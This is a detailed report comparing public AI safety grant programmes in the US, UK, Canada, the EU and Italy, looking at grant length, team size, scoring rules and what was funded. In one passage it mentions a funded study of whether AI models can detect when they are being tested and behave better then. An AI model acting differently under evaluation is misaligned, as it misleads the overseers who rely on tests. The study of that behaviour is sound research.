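Most of the evidence on grant length and team size comes from other sciences. Lists of awards come from AI safety itself, although it is hard to infer causes from them. They record what public funders have paid for, through designs ranging from one-year grants to networks of 50 institutions.

| Programme | Awards | Length of each | Money for each |
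|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US, first round | 11 | Up to three or four years | Up to $1.5 million |
| Alignment Project, UK and partners | 60 | Usually 6 to 24 months | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Catalyst Projects, Canada, 2025 | 10 | One year | C$100,000 |
| Catalyst Projects, Canada, 2026 | 8 | Up to two years | Up to C$140,000 |
| Solution Networks, Canada | 2 | Two years | C$700,000 |
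| ELSA, EU | 1, shared by 26 partners | Three years | About €7 million |
| TAILOR, EU | 1, shared by more than 50 partners | Four years | About €12 million |

### American grants for systems with guarantees

NSF gives the longest of the small-team grants. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned for $20 million over two rounds. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) contributed $5 million. Its staff could observe the review, but NSF alone chose the winners.

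NSF funded research on the safety of learning-enabled systems, which have a part that learns from data, as self-driving cars do. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, list the conditions under which their guarantee would hold, and describe how they would test it. NSF acknowledged that proving safety for every possible input might be impossible, so it also accepted guarantees based on realistic but pessimistic data. It returned proposals unread if they lacked any of four required sections, including a plan for validating the method. A theorist who wanted to spend two years defining deception, without a system to test the definition on, would have struggled to write the validation plan.

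NSF offered up to $800,000 over three years for "foundation" projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for "synergy" projects, which also had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. In the first round, NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 awards. At least three must have been synergy projects, because 11 foundation projects could have received at most $8.8 million, and replacing one with a synergy project would raise that limit by only $700,000.

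The teams were small, with five of the 11 projects involving one institution, five involving two and one involving three. Tucker describes a project on autonomous systems run by three professors at two universities. One of the professors used to be a postdoc in the project leader's laboratory. Colleagues who know each other that well probably avoid some of the coordination problems that Cummings and Kiesler found.

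The University of Pennsylvania won an award of each size. Its robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, lists the project by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas as a foundation award. Matni and Pappas are working with Berkeley on systems that keep learning after release, and on how much risk such a system should take to learn. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the synergy award, which brings together specialists in robotics, formal methods and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They want a robot to learn this way while obeying a written specification.

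The synergy project's title includes the word "conformal", which normally refers to a statistical method for limiting prediction errors. Suppose a robot's camera estimates the distance to an obstacle. The team compares 99 estimates with the true distances, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 95th. If the next scene comes from the same conditions as those 99, there is at least a 95% chance that its error will be no larger than the 95th. The robot can then keep that much extra distance from the obstacle.

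This guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every possible image, and it can fail if the robot encounters fog that wasn't in the test data. But a team can produce it within an ordinary grant and spend the remaining time on harder problems, such as what happens when conditions change.

NSF announced these awards in late 2023, so the three-year projects should finish around the end of 2026. Researchers then have 120 days to submit final reports, and the four-year projects run for another year. It is too early to say whether the longer awards produced better research.

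In February 2025, researchers with these grants met others in the field for a one-day workshop, and the resulting agenda is a kind of interim product. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that robots and other autonomous machines prompted the programme, and that safety is less well defined for chatbots. An engineer can write "stay one metre from any person" as a specification for a robot, which makes a three-year project on guarantees easier to plan.

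### Short British grants for alignment

Britain's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, most projects should last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. If theoretical research needs long grants, this programme is likely to have funded little of it.

Public funding seems to have supported quite a lot of theoretical work. OpenAI, which contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund, lists computational complexity, game theory and cryptography among the subjects the fund covers. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the funded projects, two of which are largely theoretical.

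One project comes from the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They work on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good result. Auctions are a standard example. They plan to apply these tools to AI systems, whose designers, unlike auctioneers, can make a participant forget. The project will study when a system should remember its dealings with a user and when forgetting would make it easier to control.

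In the other, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible models an ordinary optimiser will produce. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The grant pays to test it at a larger scale and to find out whether its predictability can help steer training towards safer models.

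In both cases the main tool existed before the grant. A short award can pay for the next step in a theoretical programme that someone has already spent years on, but it is less clear that it could pay for the first step, when a researcher has only a question. The winners also include professors with permanent posts, who can keep thinking about a problem after the grant ends.

Some awards fund more work than their length suggests. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, received two years of funding for five full-time researchers, or ten person-years of work. They are studying whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, because evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved better during tests. Five people can try several approaches at once, and two years is probably enough to learn which work on current models. The same funding would help less with a proof in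 which each step depends on the previous one.

The institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. It asked for ideas that went beyond incremental improvement, but also for "clear, tangible outputs". A new benchmark easily meets both requirements, but a new definition of safe behaviour might not count as a tangible output.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That success rate, at most 7.5%, is less than half the Horizon Europe average. The institute had scheduled one week for the initial screening. If it kept to that schedule, reviewers can't have spent long on each application, and unfamiliar ideas may need more explanation than familiar ones.

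Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor from the institute. Sponsors can also stay involved during the project. Under Manso's model, this is an advantage because a sponsor who has discussed the failed attempts can tell whether they failed because the problem was hard or because the team didn't put in enough effort.

The institute pays monthly, after the work is done and only once it receives reports on milestones. It will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but an independent researcher may not be able to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets out the same arrangement for the Challenge Fund, a separate scheme that offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and misuse.

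The larger problem for these teams is finding further funding. When the awards were announced in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round, and the UK AI Security Institute expected to open it that summer. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A team that started a one-year project in March 2026 needs new money by March 2027, and may have planned to apply to the round that didn't open.

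### Canadian grants of one or two years

Canada's AI Safety Institute funds outside research through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The first grants were small, giving ten projects C$100,000 each for one year, with support for up to two postdocs (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

All ten had at least one investigator who held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post that CIFAR funds separately. For chair holders, a one-year grant adds to an established laboratory. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey were in a similar position, but a postdoc hired for one year is not.

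One of the ten projects shows how much a team might try to do in that year. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto is working on rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She wants a system that can turn documents such as company training manuals into formal rules that people can check. In a year, a small group could plausibly build a prototype and try it on a few manuals. But manuals leave out many details. For example, the instruction to "issue refunds promptly" lacks a deadline, a spending limit and an exception for suspected fraud, all of which a formal rule needs. Finding out which missing details matter could take much longer than building the prototype.

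Four Canadian teams later joined the Alignment Project. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is using her award to estimate how often very rare failures occur in language models.

Simple testing works badly for measuring rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests. Statisticians have methods that need fewer samples for other rare events, such as floods. One method is to divide the event into stages. If a failure requires six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, the overall chance is one in a million, but a tester can estimate the chance of each stage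 with perhaps a thousand tests.

It is hard to find stages that make sense for a language model. Still, the statistical tools exist and few people have used them on these models, so a year of work could produce something useful. This is a good example of fairly novel research that does not need a long grant.

CIFAR's second set of Catalyst Projects allowed more time but less money per year than the first. Under the call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), researchers in the social sciences and humanities could request up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. CIFAR published the weights reviewers would use: 35% for potential impact on society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for feasibility and the applicants' record, and 10% for combining disciplines.

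Suppose reviewers score two proposals out of 10. A bold one gets 9 for originality, 6 for impact and 4 for feasibility. A safer one gets 6, 8 and 9 on the same criteria. If both get 7 on everything else, the safer proposal wins 7.4 to 6.7. Even a 10 for originality would raise the bold proposal only to 6.95. Impact has the most weight, and it is harder to predict for an unfamiliar idea.

CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight, which together receive more than C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). They include work on Indigenous governance of AI, professional certification for AI systems, and chatbots that imitate empathy.

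For at least one of these projects, the length of the grant limits what the researchers can learn. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are testing whether voters become easier to persuade when they talk to the same chatbot repeatedly. Most earlier studies looked at a single conversation. The team has at most two years to design the experiment, recruit voters, survey them several times and analyse the answers. It can probably follow people for months, but it can't find out what happens after five years of daily conversations, which is arguably the more important question for a democracy.

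CIFAR also funds two Solution Networks, the closest Canadian equivalent to a consortium. Each receives C$700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). One deals with AI-generated evidence in court and the other with unequal treatment of languages.

Some researchers have combined short grants into a longer programme. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, won a one-year Catalyst grant in June 2025 to infer the hidden reasons behind what language models write and use this to build a monitor for AI agents. Eight months later, LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won an Alignment Project award for "Scientist AI", a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two projects look closely related. Ricón recommends roughly this approach, funding one long idea through a series of short grants, but few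 applicants have Bengio's reputation to help them get the second grant.

More stable funding may be coming. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that Canada's three national AI institutes and its AI Safety Institute received commitments of more than C$200 million in June 2026. CIFAR's safety grants since June 2025 total only about C$4–5 million. The national institutes do much besides safety, but an institute with its own budget can keep employing a researcher after a project grant ends.

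### European networks

The EU has also funded networks much larger than any of these teams. TAILOR, led by Linköping University in Sweden, began in 2020 and studied how to make AI trustworthy by combining machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation. ELSA, led by the German security research centre CISPA, began in 2022 and works on robustness, privacy and human oversight.

Divided equally, ELSA's funding comes to about €90,000 a year for each of its 26 partners, and TAILOR's comes to less than €60,000 a year for each of its 50 or more partners. That might pay for one junior researcher per partner, so most of the scientists in these networks need other grants for their main research.

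The TAILOR and ELSA networks paid for things a single laboratory would have little reason to provide. TAILOR wrote a shared research roadmap and funded visits between laboratories, and ELSA set up common benchmarks and competitions. These could be useful to a long-term project, but neither network gave a small group enough money to spend several years on one hard question.

It is also difficult to say what research the EU got for this money. NSF's list has 11 titles, each with a description, but the EU's records show a network as one project, however many subjects its partners study. The partners' papers often acknowledge several grants, so counting publications would credit the network with work that other grants funded.

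### Sorting the awards

The next table sorts 39 awards by their main subject. It includes NSF's first round, all 20 Catalyst Projects and Solution Networks, and eight of the Alignment Project's 60 awards. Those eight are the three that the institute described in its announcement, the ELLIS project and the four in Canada. "Robustness and safe control" means keeping a system safe despite attacks, unusual inputs or physical surprises. "Other safeguards" includes filters, training methods and tools for human oversight.

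| Main subject | NSF, 2023 | Canada, June 2025 | Canada, later rounds | Alignment Project, 8 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness and safe control | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Formal specification and verification | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Social and legal research | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Other safeguards | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
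| Total | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Interpretability is the study of how a model reaches its answers. Many awards could go in more than one row. The Pennsylvania robot project counts as formal specification but is also about safe control, and the Stanford optimiser could count as a safeguard instead of theory. Two of Canada's social science projects rely heavily on economic theory. The eight Alignment Project awards are not a random sample, so the programme's true share of theory could be well below five in eight.

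Even so, the programmes differ by more than borderline cases could explain. Nine of NSF's 11 awards went to robustness or formal methods, compared with four of the ten in Canada's first round and none of the Alignment Project's eight.

The funders' choice of subject explains what the NSF and CIFAR programmes funded at least as well as grant length does. NSF's programme offered the longest grants for small teams and funded the most formal verification, as the grant-length hypothesis would predict, but NSF had also asked for guarantees. CIFAR had restricted its 2026 Catalyst call to social scientists and humanities scholars. The Alignment Project's theoretical work is evidence against the hypothesis, since it won funding under a one-year default.

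NSF's two project sizes come closest to a fair comparison because applicants answered the same call in the same year. However, the two sizes differed in funding and required experiments, and their lengths differed by only a year. The list of 11 also doesn't cover the whole programme. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes another of the programme's awards, on combining two kinds of machine learning.

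The researchers missing from the lists of funded projects may matter more than those on them. A mathematician with a ten-year plan may have seen that grants last one year by default and not applied, leaving no record. Another may have applied with only the part of the plan that would produce a paper by month 12, and so appear to have wanted a small project. Comparing the subjects and timescales of the Alignment Project's roughly 740 rejected applications with those of the winners would be very informative, but it would not identify researchers who never applied.

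The wording of a call for proposals can reveal some of this pressure. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) examined 40,514 American grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Some promoted AI in ways that spending records didn't capture. The paper is about how agencies govern AI rather than about safety research, but the same method could help here. NSF's list of winners doesn't show that NSF had ruled out research on defending systems against adversaries, so anyone who saw only the list might conclude that American researchers had no interest in it.

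### What 53 experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside standard for comparison. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated research areas from a list of 105, mostly about language models. They gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. The importance score was for how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score was for how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

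| Research area | People rating it | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| How language models reason internally | 3–4 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 8 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Access control for AI systems | 4 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

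Nine of the 15 highest-ranked areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. Traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise funders to make investments of less than $10 million, lasting up to two years, in tests for dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI and environments for studying groups of AI agents. They recommend investments of more than $10 million, lasting two to five years, in coordinated work on the security of AI systems and the computers that run them.

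The short list partly reflects the two-year period the experts were asked to consider, because an area that needs six years will score badly over two. For example, getting models to reveal what they know scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, a product of 13.8. If a longer period raised its tractability to 4.25, the product would rise to 18.1, level with the area ranked ninth. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term research at a disadvantage, and they separately list the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability.

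That separate list includes two areas aimed at a deeper understanding of how models reason and what knowledge they contain but don't reveal. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, but their advice for two to five years covers only security. A funder who read only the summary table would miss the part most relevant to long-term research.

The ranking also rests on few responses. Only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part, and the top-ranked area had three ratings for importance. If one of those three people had answered 3 instead of 5, the area's product would have fallen from 21.25 to about 18.4, moving it from first place to sixth. Formal verification is not among the 15 most promising areas or those with the largest gaps. The experts may have rated it low, or it may be one of the 29 areas left out of the ranking because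 too few people rated them.

The 39 awards include surprisingly few evaluations compared with this advice. Only four have evaluation or testing as their main subject, and one of those is a stress test for self-driving cars. The ELLIS project on models that can detect when they are being tested is the closest match to the experts' priorities. The Alignment Project's theory awards look almost like the opposite of what the experts wanted, although the work on groups of AI agents addresses one of their favourite subjects, using game theory, which is one of their less favoured methods.

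The funders may still have chosen well. AI companies, non-profits and government institutes already run many evaluations, so a public grant for theory may fill a larger gap. NSF also wrote its call for proposals almost two years before the survey began, and was thinking more about robots than chatbots.

The mismatch between what experts think is needed and what public programmes fund is clearest in security. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in this area, where the experts saw a need for large, long-term investments. NSF excluded defence against adversaries from its programme. Britain's Challenge Fund covers attacks on AI systems but offers at most £200,000 per project.

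The amounts differ even more than the subjects. The experts were asked what $10 million could do for one research area in two years. NSF spread about that much across 11 projects and up to four years, and a 2025 Canadian Catalyst grant was worth C$100,000, less than 1% of $10 million. An area that looks tractable with $10 million may look much less tractable to a postdoc with one year and a share of a Catalyst grant.

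## The rules of Italy's recovery-plan AI partnership

Italy has funded AI research on a much larger scale than any of these programmes. In March 2022 its Ministry of University and Research (MUR) offered €1.61 billion for 10 to 14 partnerships on themes it had chosen. The partnership on the foundations of AI, Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), received €114.5 million for three years, more than nine times TAILOR's budget. FAIR covers much more than safety, but its plans include trustworthy AI and formal safety guarantees. FAIR is useful for studying how written rules shape research because the ministry set the length and the limits on size before anyone applied.

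### Paying countries for milestones

The money came from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which the EU set up in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. The facility amounted to €577 billion in January 2026 and covers measures that countries carry out between February 2020 and August 2026, according to the European Court of Auditors' *RRF traceability and transparency* (2026). To get a share, each country wrote a recovery plan listing reforms and investments, with milestones or targets for each. Education and research account for €30.8 billion, or 14%, of Italy's plan, according to the economists Biagi, Crociata and colleagues.

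Apart from an advance, the European Commission pays a country for reaching its milestones, whatever the measures cost. Suppose a country expects to spend €100 million on hiring 1,000 researchers by a certain date. If it hires them for €90 million, the payment stays the same. If it hires only 900, or hires the last 100 after August 2026, it may lose money.

This system doesn't necessarily discourage risky research. A government can meet a hiring target even if all the new researchers' experiments fail, so an uncertain project can meet such a target more easily than one for patents or working prototypes. The auditors complain that the milestones measure outputs more than results, which is a fair objection on behalf of taxpayers. The closing date is a bigger problem for risky research, because it gives ministries a strong reason to prefer programmes that will finish on time.

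Countries could also have freed researchers from reporting their costs, but few seem to have done so. The European Court of Auditors examined ten countries and found that they generally reimbursed what recipients had actually spent. Italy wasn't among the ten, but its call also required partners to report their spending under a list of eligible costs, according to the University of Florence's slides for applicants, *Avviso Pubblico per la creazione di Partenariati Estesi*. Reporting was somewhat easier because the call used standard rates for staff and a flat 15% of staff costs for overheads. FAIR's researchers therefore had to account for their costs as well as meet the facility's deadline.

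### Three years, with two months to spare

The next table shows how the ministry fitted a three-year programme into the time available. The competition dates come from the Florence slides and MUR's *Decreto Direttoriale n. 1243 del 02 08 2022* (2022), and FAIR's end date comes from the University of Bologna's *FAIR*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | The ministry issues the call |
| 6 April to 13 May 2022 | Applicants submit outline proposals |
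| 7 July 2022 | The ministry appoints the expert panels |
| 2 August 2022 | The ministry approves the results |
| 11 October 2022 | The ministry awards the grants |
| 31 December 2025 | FAIR's 36 months end |
| 28 February 2026 | Latest end date for any partnership |
| August 2026 | The EU facility ends |

The ministry made the awards 151 days after the application deadline, compared with an average of 273 days to a signed agreement in Horizon Europe. During those 151 days, the winning teams also wrote full proposals and negotiated them with the ministry. Applicants had 59 days from the date of the call to assemble hundreds of researchers from up to 25 institutions, which must have been much easier for people who already worked together.

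Every partnership got 36 months. The ministry could grant an extension, but not beyond 28 February 2026, so FAIR could gain two months at most. The full grant cycle, from the call to the planned end, took about 45 months, slightly less than the 49 estimated for SAFEXPLAIN, even though FAIR had more money and was a far larger programme.

Someone who joined six months after the programme started had 30 months left. Italian doctorates normally last three years, so a student who enrolled after January 2023 would still be writing a thesis when the programme ended.

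The partnerships also had to report every two months, or 18 times in three years. If, as a rough guess, each report took one person at each of 25 institutions three days, the total would be about six person-years, under 1% of the work in a programme of FAIR's size. The time spent on reporting may therefore matter less than what such frequent reports can show. Two months is long enough to hire someone or buy a computer, but a team working on a difficult proof may have nothing new to report for much longer.

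### How large a partnership could be

The call limited almost every aspect of size. The figures for FAIR come from Politecnico di Milano's *Kick-off meeting of FAIR* and the ministry's (MUR) project description, *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*.

| | Rule | FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | €80–160 million | €114.5 million |
| Established researchers | 250–350 | 350 |
| Spokes | 5–10 | 10 |
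| Institutions in the spokes | At most 25 | 25 |
| New fixed-term researchers | At least 100 | 150 |
| Share of the grant for cascade calls | 10–50% | 40% |

FAIR has the maximum number of established researchers, spokes and institutions that the rules allowed. Its organisers might have built a larger partnership without these limits, or they may have assumed that reviewers would favour the largest one permitted, since applicants had to demonstrate "critical mass". Either way, the limits seem to have determined FAIR's size more than any calculation of how many people the research needed.

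Each of the 350 established researchers had to give the programme only three months a year. At that minimum, they contribute as much time as 88 people working full time, which is less than 150 full-time recruits would contribute. Much of the sustained work would therefore fall to people on temporary contracts. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants did little to make professors outside the tenure system more interested in risky projects, and FAIR's recruits had three years at most.

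FAIR passes on part of its money through competitions called cascade calls, which fund even shorter projects. If a spoke publishes a cascade call in month 10 and the winners start in month 16, they have at most 20 months before the programme ends. That could be enough time for a small company to build and test a prototype, but a group starting a new line of theory might only just have found the right question to work on.

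### Money for the South and for the climate

At least 40% of the call's money, or €644 million, had to go to Italy's eight southern regions. This rule had a political aim, to narrow the gap between the country's richer and poorer halves, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its effect on research. Southern universities coordinate four of the 14 partnerships. Within FAIR, the universities of Bari and Calabria lead spokes, and Catania co-leads another.

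A regional quota narrows the choice of teams, which could lower quality if most of the leading groups are elsewhere. But it might also give some original researchers a chance that an ordinary competition might not. Veugelers and colleagues found that European Research Council panels penalised novel work more heavily when the applicant came from outside the top host institutions.

The environmental rules are harder to justify for AI. At least 30% of the AI partnership's activity had to count as research on the low-carbon economy and climate, and another 20% as research on the circular economy (reusing materials instead of discarding them). These rules probably existed because EU law required each country to devote at least 37% of its recovery plan to climate goals, and the ministry spread part of that obligation across its research themes.

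Half of a programme on the foundations of AI therefore had to fit two environmental categories. Three of FAIR's ten spokes consider environmental or biological principles in the design of AI. If the spokes were the same size, these three would account for 30% of the activity, so some of the other spokes' work must have counted too. Those spokes may have qualified without much difficulty, since a more efficient learning algorithm uses less electricity, and a team proving that a controller is safe could choose a power grid as its example. Researchers may have changed how they described their work more than the work itself, but a team studying deception by chatbots would have found it hard to describe its work in environmental terms.

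### The scoring grid

Panels of three experts scored the outline proposals out of a total of 140 points.

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum to pass | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and scientific quality | 50 | 25 | 36% |
| Characteristics, feasibility and control | 60 | 30 | 43% |
| Impact | 30 | 15 | 21% |

Only the highest-scoring proposal in each theme could go on to the next stage, and it needed at least 70 points. This was half the available points, whereas Horizon Europe normally requires two-thirds. The three minimums already add up to 70, so the overall threshold made no difference.

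The grid breaks the three criteria into 14 sub-criteria, none of which mentions novelty or risk. As in Horizon Europe, an original idea could earn points for scientific quality, but proposals did not have to include one.

The weights also favour a reliable plan. If two proposals have equal impact scores, a safe one with 38 points for science and 54 for feasibility beats a bold one with all 50 points for science and 41 for feasibility. For feasibility, applicants had to divide the work explicitly among the institutions and show that it was ready to start in line with the recovery plan's deadlines. The University of Florence calls this *cantierabilità*, a public-works term that means roughly "shovel-readiness". The requirement is sensible for a country that may lose money if it finishes late, but it is easier to meet when the team already knows what the steps will be.

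One sub-criterion rewards a rise in technology readiness level. This is slightly odd in a call for basic research, with an AI theme called "foundational aspects", but it doesn't rule out theory. Taking an idea from level 1 to level 3 is as large a rise as taking a prototype from 4 to 6. The criterion is harder to meet for work that may stay at level 1 for years. The researcher in the earlier example, with her notebook of failed definitions of deception, could not honestly promise any rise.

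The panels had little time to look for unconventional ideas. The ministry appointed the experts on 7 July and had their results by 1 August. Applicants had to attach a CV of up to five pages for everyone involved, so a proposal with 350 researchers could include 1,750 pages of CVs.

### Ten spokes and seven cross-cutting projects

FAIR's hub, a foundation in Pisa, handles management and reporting. The National Research Council coordinates the partnership, and the ten spokes do the research. MUR groups the spokes roughly as follows.

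| Main aim | Spokes and their leaders |
|---|---|
| AI that works well with people | Human-centred AI (Pisa), symbiotic AI (Bari), pervasive AI (Bologna) |
| AI that works safely in noisy or changing conditions | Integrative AI (Fondazione Bruno Kessler), resilient AI (Campus Bio-Medico, Rome), adaptive AI (Politecnico di Milano), high-quality AI (Sapienza, Rome) |
| AI designed on environmental or biological principles | Edge and exascale AI (Politecnico di Torino), green-aware AI (Calabria), bio-socio-cognitive AI (Italian Institute of Technology, with Catania) |

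Seven projects bring together researchers from several spokes. Five cover trustworthy AI, language and vision, reasoning about individuals and societies, systems that request human supervision when needed, and data management. The other two cover machine learning. Mathematicians and physicists lead one of these, which fits the partnership's plan to study why and when machine learning methods work.

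The trustworthy AI project is the most relevant to formal verification. Six spokes contribute to it, and their work includes formal methods to provide and verify safety guarantees, as well as ways to build legal requirements into a system and measure its compliance with regulation. Specialists in law, ethics and philosophy lead the project. This combination is good in principle, because a logician may need a lawyer's help to decide what a system must never do.

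Dividing the grant equally gives each spoke about €3.8 million a year. FAIR planned to spend €45.4 million of its grant through cascade calls, and subtracting that leaves about €2.3 million per spoke per year. The true figure is probably in between, because public spokes could also use their cascade calls to hire temporary researchers and buy equipment. Each spoke has two to four research institutions, so even €2.3 million comes to roughly €920,000 a year per institution, about ten times the average for an ELSA partner.

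Much less would have reached formal verification. Suppose the seven cross-cutting projects shared all the money left after the cascade calls, and the trustworthy AI project divided its part equally among its three kinds of work. Formal methods would then get €3.3 million over three years, slightly less than SAFEXPLAIN's whole budget. This estimate is high in one respect, because the same money also has to fund the spokes' own research, but it omits any work on formal methods that some spokes may have done in their own programmes.

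### Fewer, larger groups

FAIR's proposal argues that Italian AI research was too fragmented, with many groups working alone or "in small constellations" without the scale to gain more influence. Research Italy's *The future of Artificial Intelligence passes through the FAIR partnership* reported that Marco Conti, who chairs FAIR's scientific and technical committee, also wanted to train researchers and keep them in Italy. These aims are reasonable, partly because small groups that work apart may duplicate each other's software and data.

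The hub-and-spoke structure also avoids some of the problems of a large consortium. FAIR's spokes include 18 research institutions, but only 20 of the 153 possible pairs share a spoke, so most of the daily work can involve just two or three institutions. Cross-cutting projects that span several spokes are more exposed to the coordination problems that Cummings and Kiesler found.

But reducing fragmentation can also reduce the number of independent ideas. The ministry chose one winner per theme, so a group that disagreed with FAIR's agenda could not win a smaller grant under the same call to pursue its own. FAIR's €114.5 million would have paid for about 28 projects of SAFEXPLAIN's expected size, though some would probably have overlapped, and 28 separate competitions would have taken much longer to run. The ten spokes preserve some variety, and the cascade calls let outsiders take part, but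 only if their proposed research fitted the partnership's programme.

### One bid for the AI theme

MUR received 24 proposals for the 14 themes. Eight themes attracted two proposals, one attracted three, and the other five, including AI, attracted only one each. FAIR therefore had no rival and only had to reach the minimum scores. The 60 points for feasibility can't have led the experts to choose it over a bolder proposal, so the record of the competition doesn't support the conclusion that the scoring grid made Italian AI research cautious.

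The grid may still have influenced what FAIR's organisers wrote, particularly if they expected competition. Their proposal promises prototypes and a "from-lab-to-market" approach with seven companies, as applicants hoping to score well on technology readiness might. However, the ministry required proposals to involve private organisations to be eligible. The government had also called for more AI-based innovation in its national AI strategy, published four months before the call. The companies would probably have taken part under a different grid too.

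The rules may help explain why nobody else applied. An institution could join only one proposal per theme, and if it joined two, the ministry counted only the one that arrived first. A rival would have needed at least 250 established researchers from institutions that had not joined FAIR, which already included the National Research Council and many of the country's best-known technical universities. But the quantum science and neuroscience themes had the same rules, and each drew two proposals. AI researchers may have been better organised. Six of FAIR's institutions had set up a national doctoral programme in AI the year before, and FAIR presented its proposal as the response of the whole Italian AI community.

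Grant size also had little to do with scores or scientific needs. The call allowed grants of €80 million to €160 million, but the 14 partnerships each received between €114.5 million and €115.9 million, according to MUR's *Decreti di ammissione al finanziamento Avviso D.D. 341 del 15.03.2022*. An equal split of €1.61 billion would have given each one €115 million. The ministry seems to have divided the money almost equally among subjects as different as food, telecommunications and infectious diseases, so a more ambitious plan brought almost no extra funding.

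The conditions that every applicant had to meet had the clearest effects. FAIR planned for 36 months because the ministry allowed nothing else, and it hired at least 100 temporary researchers because it would otherwise have been ineligible. It is much less clear whether these conditions changed the questions that researchers chose. All 14 partnerships ran for the same length of time under the same size limits, so comparing them can't show what effect six years or a smaller team would have had.

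The nine contested themes could provide better evidence of whether the grid favoured caution. If it did, the ten losing proposals should tend to be more novel than the winners, with higher scores for science and lower scores for feasibility. But the ministry published only the list of winners with its decision, not the table of scores. Ten proposals would also be a very small sample, given how much reviewers' scores vary by chance.

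The EU, not Italy, set the closing date, so the ministry could not have used this money for an eight-year programme. Within that limit, it could have funded several AI partnerships instead of one, added points for novelty or asked for fewer reports. It could also have promised money from the national budget for the best groups after 2025, which would have given researchers some reason to start on promising but slow ideas.

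## What recovery-plan AI programmes produced and left behind

FAIR presented its results in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025, three weeks before its planned end. A decree from Italy's research ministry, the Ministero dell'Università e della Ricerca, had just given FAIR and the other partnerships until 30 April 2026 to finish their work, spending and reports, two months longer than the call allowed. But the ministry signed it only on 19 November, when a researcher whose contract ended in December had probably already started looking for another job.

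The ministry wanted to give partners time to spend the money and account for it. By June 2025, Italy had spent only about a third of the €12.5 billion for research in its recovery plan, according to *Il PNRR e la ricerca*, a presentation by Perani from the national statistics office. *Quali prospettive per la ricerca nelle università?* (Cignarella and Turati, 2024) puts the share spent by the 14 partnerships at 41%. Some of the delay was in payments rather than research, so these figures don't mean that most of the work remained.

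### What FAIR presented

Fondazione FAIR's *FAIR General Conference 2025 programma* (2025) lists 50 research talks in ten sessions, plus tutorials, posters and company presentations. The subjects ranged from seagrass to measuring blood pressure from video. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *For a Human-Centered AI* (2025) highlights Minerva, which it calls the first native Italian large language model, and a planning tool for tourism in Trentino that predicts tourist numbers and suggests preparations such as adding parking spaces.

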